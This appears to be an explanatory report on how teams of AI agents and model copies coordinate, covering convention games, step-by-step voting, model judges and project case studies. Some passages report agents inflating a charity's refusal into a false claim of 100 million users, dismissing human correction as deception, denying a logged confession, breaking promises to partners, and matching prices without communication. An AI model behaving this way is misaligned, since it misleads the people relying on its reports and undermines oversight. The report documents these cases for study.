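Some tasks reward agents for making the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Two players, who could not communicate, scored in one version if their answers matched and in another if their answers differed.

| Goal | Two copies of a model agreed | Two people agreed |
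|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give different answers | 27% | 3.5% |

Copies were more than twice as good as people at making the same choice and much worse at making different ones. Their written reasoning shows that they usually understood when they had to differ, because they wrote that they should pick something obscure, but they often picked the same obscure thing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same pattern in simple economic games. In those games, knowing that the partner was a copy helped agents when they had to match but not when they had to differ.

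Agreement between copies can be unwelcome to others. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents that sold the same product matched one another's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them.

Being alike is a less reliable way for agents to coordinate when they need a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if everyone follows it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game for two players who have never met. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off. Bob sees only the light and must guess the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead remove the wall between them, which takes 5 points off their score but lets Bob see the animal, so the pair is sure of 5 points. Using the light is better only if the players have more than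 a 75% chance of reading it the same way.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, so two copies of it did well together. GPT-5.2 read "on" as a dog, so a pair with one of each model failed. Each model's output described its own rule as natural. Results got worse when Hayler and colleagues told agents that their partner was an identical copy, although this should have made a shared rule easier to find. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models that had reliably played safe also began to take the risk. The agents behaved as if all copies shared a convention, even though their model did not have a stable one.

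Models that wrote a program to play the game had similar trouble. Many tried to use alphabetical order, putting "cat" before "dog" but wrongly putting "on" before "off". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gives the opposite pairing. Two programs by the same model could therefore be incompatible.

### What makes copies differ, and what it costs

A team of copies can escape the symmetry problem if its members have some way to tell each other apart and all know what each should do as a result. DPBench tested several ways of doing this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

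| Change | Deadlock | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| A rule for which fork to take first, based on each philosopher's number | 0% | Somebody must know the rule in advance |
| An instruction to vary the timing at random | 0% | Less than half as many meals as with the rule |
| One round of messages before acting | 86.7% | Extra messages for no clear gain |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | Four to five times as many model calls |
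| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | A different task |

One round of messages probably fails because all five agents announce the same plan at once, and none can revise its plan after reading the others' messages. A shared board has the same weakness if every agent starts at once and finds it empty. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but adds that its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

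Giving each copy a different label also does little on its own to stop them from making the same choices. Yuan and colleagues named one agent Leader and the other Follower, then had them collect eight balls in at most ten steps. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the model's randomness switched off, the pair never finished. After each collision, both agents changed their choice in the same way and collided again, because the names didn't determine which agent should take which ball.

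Asking each agent to predict what its partner would do helped only somewhat. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to pick the same ball, which they could manage without predicting, but only about 30% accurate when they had to split up. Yuan and colleagues propose having each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part assigned to its own label. Copies tend to arrive at the same division, so their similarity helps them coordinate. Across the ball game and two similar tasks, success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with this method. It also did better on two established benchmarks, but requires all the agents to see the same scene.

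Adding randomness is an easy alternative. Ballestero and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Copies then became better at giving different answers and worse at giving the same one, but people were still better than the copies at differing and worse at matching. Asking a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random also helped copies differ.

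Hayler and colleagues instead gave all agents the same short list of principles, which told them to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. In the game with the light, agents then consistently removed the wall. Across nine such games, the list reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option even in games where they had time to establish a convention.

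None of these measures changes the weights, so a false belief, or an aim that the developers did not intend, is still present in every copy. A team can mix models to reduce that risk. In SynthAVE, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to 1.9 independent votes in the first case and 2.9 in the second. Agreement Overstates Evidence found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Mixing also has drawbacks, because the best model's vote counts no more than a weaker one's, and different models lack the conventions that copies share. In debates run by Wynn and colleagues, mixed teams often ended with worse answers than they started with.

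A developer can also give copies different information. Two copies that read the same company filing may both overlook a problem disclosed in a footnote, but a copy that reads the auditor's letter may find the same problem described there in plain words. The team then depends on that copy to recognise that the others need this information and to pass it on.

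## Voting, checking and small steps as error correction

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, a noisy phone line corrupts some bits, so the sender adds extra bits that the receiver uses to find and correct the errors. A team of copies can do something similar without talking to each other. The team splits the job into very small steps, several copies do each step separately, and a program compares their answers before the next step begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method to get more than a million correct moves in a row from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

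### A million moves without a mistake

The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In 2025, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but almost never with many more disks.

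Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to fresh copies. Each copy's context held the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The copy replied with a move and the resulting position, which the harness passed on. The next copy needs nothing else from earlier steps, so every context stays short.

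At least three copies answered each step without seeing one another's replies, so no copy could persuade another to drop a correct answer. The harness accepted the first answer to lead every other by k = 3 votes. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked another copy instead. A position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once counted as wrongly formatted.

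These discards had little effect on average accuracy, because confused replies were rare, but they reduced shared mistakes. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. On step 539,011, one copy thought it could move a disk that lay under another. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit its length limit. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole task. This happened on many more steps when the harness accepted long replies and tried to repair malformed ones.

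The team finished the puzzle without an error. Three rounds of voting settled most steps, and the number still undecided fell steeply with each round after that.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and the wrong one gets w votes. It contains w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the reverse. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is, so the right answer is also that many times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers must win eventually, so

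P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. The table shows what happens for copies that are right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
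| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

GPT-4.1 mini did better than 99% on these steps, which is why k = 3 was enough.

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of 99, so a task of 99 million steps needs a lead of five to succeed with probability 0.99. It takes about 124 times as many votes as the million-step task, because it has 99 times as many steps and each step takes 5.1 votes instead of 4.1. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the task's length. The votes for each step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the task's length.

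The same arithmetic explains why the steps have to be small. If one copy did 1,000 steps before the vote, its whole answer would be right about four times in 100,000 (0.99^1000). Voting could still find the right answer, but the copies would have to produce tens of thousands of answers before two right ones matched. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the computation needed for a vote grows exponentially with the number of steps each copy takes.

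### What the method takes for granted

Few tasks suit this method as well as Towers of Hanoi. The researchers knew the correct way to split the job and wrote the strategy into every prompt. They distinguish *insight* (forming a plan) from *execution* (carrying it out) and tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and chose it to measure how long a model can work without making a mistake.

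The harness must also detect when two replies are the same. This is easy for a reply like "move disk 2 to the second peg", but two good summaries of a contract will almost never match word for word.

The hardest requirement is that the right answer must be the copies' most common reply on every step, not only on average. Suppose the copies are right 40% of the time on one step and give the same wrong answer the other 60%. The formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10, because more votes make the more common answer more likely to win. If a task contains such a step, its chance of success can't exceed the chance of getting that step right, however well the copies do elsewhere.

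A developer may not find such a step in advance. Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates by sampling steps, which they could do because they knew every right answer. But a random sample of 10,000 of the million steps has a 99% chance of missing any particular one.

The vote came closest to failing at step 10,241. The only legal move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg and put it on disk 13. Some copies read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. In writing down the new position, some of these copies put disk 13 at one end of the list and others put it at the opposite end, so the harness counted their votes as two different answers. The right answer took 18 rounds of voting to win. If the harness had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted as one answer competing against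 it.

A calculation in *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) shows that voting works much better when the wrong votes are split among different answers. It assumes a model that answers correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time, and not at all otherwise. The right answer wins a vote of 16 in 7.4% of cases if the wrong answers are all identical, and in 88.7% if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers. Copies of a model tend to share their wrong answers, which limits how much voting among them can help.

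### A puzzle that defeats the vote

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same kind of vote on Checkers Jumping. The player must swap a block of n red pieces with a block of n blue ones on a row with one empty cell. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 13 needs only 195, and each copy again received the winning strategy. The table gives the share of runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

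| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One step at a time, lead of 3 votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Copies that look ahead | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The copies made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time. They usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, omitting one red piece from a long row of identical ones. Later copies had no record of earlier moves, so they could not detect the mistake. The hard moves differed between models, so a team of mixed models might avoid some of these errors.

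The last row of the table shows the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose. When copies disagree about a move, new copies predict the next eight moves instead of one, and some of them start from the previous position. The harness keeps only predictions that fit the moves already made, then takes the vote. A copy that starts one position earlier works from a different text and often makes a different mistake or none. Without this mix of starting points, success at n = 13 fell to zero again. The method shows that steps can be too small as well as too large, but it used nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting.

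The comparison leaves out one part of the original system. Meyerson and colleagues rejected positions with a missing disk, but Pushkin and Abbé included no such filter. They doubt that discarding suspicious replies would catch errors a model makes confidently. Their doubt seems justified for errors that leave the format intact, but a program that counted the pieces would easily detect a missing one.

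### Votes on open tasks

Most real jobs don't come already divided into steps. In an early test of whether copies can do the dividing themselves, Meyerson and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 mini propose ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote on how to combine them. With enough votes, the team solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, far more than one copy alone. This shows that copies can vote on a plan, but multiplication has a textbook method and one right answer. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes the approach as of limited use for open-ended research.

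Splitting a task among agents does not help every model, even when experts design the split. Anchan and Sen describe a finance task where agents follow each investor's transactions through long tables of prices. Experts gave each investor a separate pair of agents, one to extract the figures and one to calculate, and had an ordinary program coordinate them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 at about 16% higher cost, while GPT-4o's went from 22.1 to 22.6. Splitting the task gives each agent a shorter context, but this does not help an agent that often fails on short contexts too.

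Voting on each step may not work for agents that search for information, because two runs may take different routes and then have no matching steps to vote on. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested agents built on four models on 200 questions that required looking up several linked facts, running each agent ten times per question. The ten runs followed 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Developers can still use a vote on the final answers, but voting across three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. An agent that makes a wrong search early on keeps looking in the wrong place, and other copies often make the same search.

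Mehta found a better use for the extra runs, which was to answer only when three runs of the same model agreed. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, those answers were right 87 to 88% of the time, compared with 74 to 82% for a single run, but the system answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. With Gemini 3 Pro, agreement raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On 5.5 to 10% of tasks, depending on the model, the runs followed nearly identical paths to a wrong answer, and no rule based on agreement can catch those errors.

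*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for voting on office work. It is named after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. The proposed system splits a job, such as comparing an invoice with a contract, into small actions and runs each one five times, preferably on different models. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar replies, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer. If no group is large enough, the system adds four runs at a time, up to a total of 13. A model then picks the best reply from the largest group.

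Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, 14,700 times fewer than a single GPT-4o mini agent. But according to their appendix, these rates come from the formula for independent votes, not from counting mistakes in real invoices. For 13 runs that are each wrong 5% of the time, that formula gives about one error per million, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

The same paper has a second formula, for runs whose errors have a correlation r:

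error ≤ (1 − r) × (error of independent votes) + r × p

Here p, the error rate of a single run, is 0.05. The paper puts r at 0.08 for runs on different model families, so the second term is 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 errors per million. That would be about one-twelfth the error rate of a single run. To guarantee the Six Sigma target by this formula, r would have to be below about 0.00005, but the paper puts the tolerable limit at 0.99.

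### Checks that prove and checks that judge

A vote selects the most popular answer, while a verifier examines the answer itself. Some verifiers are exact. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 is harder than multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that they do. A program that does this multiplication will never accept a wrong pair, however the pair was chosen. Mathematicians call such a check *sound*. More loosely, a check is sound if it accepts any given false claim with at most some small, known probability.

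A language model acting as a judge offers no such guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers rate model judges by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures. A judge may be right 95% of the time and still accept one particular kind of mistake every time. If a team keeps generating answers until the judge approves one, the approved answer may contain that kind of mistake.

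Even a judge without such a blind spot can pass mostly wrong answers when right answers are rare. If it passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and only 1% of all answers are right, about 84% of the answers it passes are wrong.

Good model judges reach about 95% on some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with labels that people had checked twice, using 2,458 cases in which a judge had to decide whether an agent's work met one specific requirement. The scores average the accuracy on work that met the requirement and on work that did not. The best models were about as reliable as trained human annotators. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 and the annotators 94.5. On records of agents writing code, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the annotators 90.5.

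In one of the harder cases, a user asked an assistant to display a secret key, and a hidden instruction told the assistant to refuse without mentioning the rule. The assistant refused but cited the rule. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had kept its hidden instructions to itself, and wrongly answered yes because the assistant had not revealed the key. Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly accept partial evidence as enough or demand things that the requirement does not mention.

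Small steps help judges too. When one call had to judge four or five requirements at once in the coding records, every model tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points. Taking the majority of repeated judgements helped for the first three to five votes and hardly at all after that, because the remaining errors were ones the judge made every time. The three strongest models shared only 16 to 21% of their errors, so a second opinion from a different model should catch more errors than another vote from the same one.

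### How well copies check copies

In a team of copies, the judge has the same weights as the author. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured the effect of this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same wrong answers, some their own and some from the other five, in a fresh context and without knowing who had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fool every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was the judge's own. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

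Hiding the author's identity did not remove the effect, so loyalty to one's own work probably doesn't explain it. More likely, a copy that misreads a scan when answering misreads it again when checking. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Four models had to accept or reject a correction to a draft that a program had already confirmed was right. They showed little or no preference for their own drafts, so models seem to accept corrections to their own text when the evidence is clear.

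A checker can be a fresh copy of the same model or a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that reviewers found in the same work. Findings overlapped by 52.2% when two reviewers used the same model and by 37 to 46% when they used different models. A second copy therefore adds some new findings, and a different model adds somewhat more. The overlap does not show which findings were correct.

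Training can also improve checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to verify their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and they could also judge solutions from other models. But a better checker can still make the same factual errors as the copies it checks.

### What exact checking changes

An exact check removes the hardest requirement of voting, which is that the right answer must be the most common one. With a check, it only has to turn up occasionally. On the step where copies are right 40% of the time, a vote with k = 10 almost always picks the wrong answer. If a program can recognise the right answer, the harness can ask again until a reply passes, which takes 2.5 attempts on average.

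The check also stops errors from spreading. In the planted-error experiments, agents passed on a false notice because nothing in their contexts allowed them to test it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) mathematically analyzes teams whose local checks are sound, meaning they may leave a claim undecided but never confirm a false one. Work can then pass through many agents without accumulating errors. The paper treats the million-step system as closely related, though that system's votes make a false confirmation unlikely rather than impossible. The paper excludes debate because debate messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

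When results can be checked exactly, agents don't need to know which other agents to trust. An orchestrator can accept a correct result from a weak agent and reject a confident wrong one from a strong agent without understanding either. Extra copies help even if they often make mistakes, as long as checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, which is usually true with a proof checker or a test suite.

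A program checks only what it was written to check. ChatDev's chess game passed a check that its code compiled, but it could not read chess notation. Nobody can write an exact check for whether a market report is balanced or whether a contract serves the client, so on such work a team of copies has to rely on judges that may make the same mistakes.

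## Teams of copies on software and mathematics projects

Software and mathematics should suit large teams of copies better than most fields, because their results are the easiest to check exactly. Companies have tried teams of up to 10,000 agents in these fields. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of particular projects, which, unlike the controlled comparisons, seldom include a single agent with the same budget.

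### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Agents searching software for security flaws usually work alone, each on a different piece of code. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic instead had 45 copies work as a team, all with the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new.

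Agents built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way while writing 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million. Separate agents built on the same model found 21 flaws while writing 6.5 million tokens, about a third of the team's rate. But the separate agents were told to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. Its rounded figures there are about five flaws per million tokens for the team and three for the separate agents, but these count only the tokens that agents wrote, and agents that share a forum also have more to read. Much of the team's advantage came from being free to choose where to look, and a developer could give separate agents the same freedom.

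The team found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. If the two searches were independent samples of the flaws in the core code, the team would have found about 57% of all the flaws there. The true share is probably lower, because copies tend to notice the same things.

The agents in the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to beat uncoordinated searching in future. Anthropic does not report how many findings the arbiter rejected or how often it was wrong. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws. The task also suited a team because an agent that missed a flaw did not affect the others' findings.

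### Twelve hours to build a game

Agents depend on each other much more when they write one program together. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 copies 12 hours each to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. To add its work to the shared version, an agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes. If two proposals change the same lines, they conflict, and an agent has to rework its code or abandon its proposal.

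Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that were merged into the common version and how much agents worked on one another's files. An agent's code-sharing score is zero if no other agent touched its files, and close to one if the agent mostly made small additions to files that others wrote.

| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few merged, and a smaller share in larger teams | Agents changed the same files, and abandoned the work when it conflicted |
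| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most merged | Very low, since each agent kept to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Higher than the other newer models |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. This is often sensible, and software companies assign files to owners for the same reason, but it helps little when a feature needs changes in several places at once. The Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work, though their score was high only in comparison with the other teams.

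All the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to follow, and players could hardly understand the interfaces. The two measures therefore show that newer models interfere with each other less, but not that they build a better product together. A change can merge without conflict and still make the game worse, and no program in the experiment could measure whether a game was fun.

*CooperBench* (2026) tests the same difficulty with only two agents. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same open-source project, and the two features can clash unless the agents coordinate. Tests written by experts check whether both features work. Across more than 600 tasks, pairs had an average success rate 30% lower than one agent building both features. Messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents also broke promises to their partner or were wrong about what their partner was doing.

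### How Cursor reorganised its team

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how large teams of agents went wrong at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. In the first design, all agents had equal status and picked their own tasks from a shared file. To stop two agents from taking the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

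Cursor then dropped the lock and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid hard tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

The design that worked better separated planning from doing. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start further planners for particular areas. Workers carry out one task each without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that combined the workers' output and resolved conflicts, but it held up the other agents, and the workers could do the job themselves. Hundreds of agents organised in this way spent nearly a week writing a web browser from scratch and produced more than a million lines of code. Cursor later said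 the browser proved the concept but fell far short of polished software.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports Cursor's next test, which compared the old team with a redesigned one on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from 835 pages of documentation. Both teams had the same models and the same amount of time. Cursor scored the results with a test suite that the agents did not know existed, and its staff read the code afterwards to look for shortcuts.

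After four hours, the new teams passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old teams passed 11% to 77%. The table compares the two on Grok 4.5, where the difference was greatest.

| | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under two hours, when Cursor paused it | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst single file | 7,771 | 47 |
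| Packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The old team made 68,000 changes in that time, about 70 times the new team's pace. Most of them seem to have undone or repeated other agents' work. The three SQL packages are an example of what Cursor calls split-brain design, in which planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. The Decoder reports that agents in the new system write their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document, and the compiler checks the link.

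Both versions used the same models, so the differences came from the organisation of the team. This is stronger evidence that organisation matters than the ChatDev repairs, which changed the results on a few of 32 tasks. Test scores don't capture the whole difference. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both the old and the new team eventually passed every test, but the old team's code was 64,305 lines long and the new team's was 9,908.

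Lin thinks that a divided team gains more from short contexts than from working in parallel. Dividing the work keeps the details of the code from filling the planner's context and the wider plan from filling the workers' contexts. Anchan and Sen modelled the same trade-off as attention tax against handoff tax. Division also lets cheaper models do most of the work. In one run, GPT-5.5 did everything, and the workers alone cost $9,373. In another, Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the work, and the workers cost $411 in total. Whole runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565.

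The scores compare one team with another, so they do not show how far a single agent would have got. Cursor had also planned to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model's runs spiralled out of control and the company had no time to tune the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. The scores do not include this coordination failure. SQLite's source code is public and the models had probably seen it in training, so building a program that does not yet exist would be a harder test.

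Other large builds have also had firm targets. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor. 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, describes an Anthropic demonstration in which Fable 5.2 started with an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days. They produced a prototype operating system that starts on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network drivers. A demonstration can show that the system starts, but not how many attempts it took or how well the system would work in daily use.

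Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and expected existing test suites to make it much easier. SQLite and Linux have the same advantage because decades of human work have settled how they must behave, but nobody had done that work for the fantasy game.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. *Formalising* a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, including every step that a human author would skip. In August 2026, Anthropic formalised a proof of the theorem with dozens of agents, which wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for such proofs. The run took about 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

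Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine code, came from those attempts.

The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Suppose theorem T follows from statements A and B. One agent can write the proof that A and B imply T, a second can work on A, and a third can split B into two easier statements. Any agent can look up which statements are ready for work. Each statement has a description in ordinary English, so agents can search for existing results instead of proving them again.

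This arrangement avoids most of the problems that handoffs cause elsewhere, because an agent that uses A needs only the statement of A. If A is false, no agent can prove it, so the mistake wastes time but cannot reach the final result. The record of remaining work is also stored outside the agents' contexts, so it is not lost when an agent forgets.

A proof checker cannot verify that the team has proved the right theorem, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

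People contributed the plan. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was formalising a more modern proof himself. During the run, the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents which part to do next.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or directions from the researcher. One lead and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem itself. The instructions told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to ask if a task was unclear. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and sent their proofs to a shared repository where a grader checked them. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders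 of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

The second team finished in 28.7 hours. It wrote a third as many tokens as the first, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

The comparison favours the second team in some respects. It had a newer model and many more agents, and it started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) and the necessary definitions from the first formalisation. The list of 60 statements also spared the agents much of the planning, since it set out the intermediate results that led to the theorem. Still, the experiment shows that a general-purpose database can replace a specialised platform when the plan is this clear.

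When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the successful run with 1,000 agents, each agent had its own small virtual machine without internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran.

Smaller groups can use the same method on smaller theorems. Agents running on three ordinary Claude subscriptions took three days on Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

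### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

When agents formalise a known proof, people have already supplied the main idea. OpenAI's agents instead searched for a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for one agent.

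Those figures do not show how much of the work was teamwork. They fit a division of labour, but they fit redundancy equally well, with ten thousand separate attempts and a proof checker at the end.

### A village without a proof checker

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives a team of agents goals such as reducing global poverty or opening shops, where almost nothing can be checked exactly. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, and the agents share a group chat, email and documents. They run on models from several companies, so they are not copies of one model. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, treats it as a field site rather than an experiment, so the incidents it describes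 show what can happen but not how often.

In one, the agents were discussing how to use their ability to ask people to do tasks in the physical world. One agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Others added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule across 24 time zones, praising each other's ideas. Each addition made sense given the one before, but within five minutes the plan was too large for anyone to carry out.

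During the poverty project, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. They eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. No agent had a reason to go back to the original email. In the Fermat project, by contrast, an agent that tried to use a false lemma would have been stuck at once, because it could not have proved the lemma.

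Human correction did not always work either. The agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, they decided that the people were deceiving them. A later history of the Village described the episode as brave, although the agents' logs were evidence only that they had searched.

An exact record helps only if the agents trust it. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped log, but some of the others could not find the message and the group began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

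The Village's shared memory has a related weakness. The agents write guides for newcomers but do not point newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. They mostly ignore the archive because it is optional, whereas the Fermat teams had to use their shared record to pick up work.

### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | What a program could check | How the parts depended on each other | Who set the direction |
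|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw search | Little, since an agent judged the findings | Hardly at all | People chose the projects, agents chose where to look |
| Fantasy game | Whether changes merged | Strongly, through shared files | Agents, from a short brief |
| SQLite | Most of the program's behaviour, after the run | Strongly, through shared files and designs | People wrote the documentation, planner agents divided the work |
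| Fermat's Last Theorem | Every step | Strongly, through exact statements | A published proof, plus a researcher or a list of statements |
| AI Village | Almost nothing | Strongly, through chat and memory | People set broad goals, agents did the rest |

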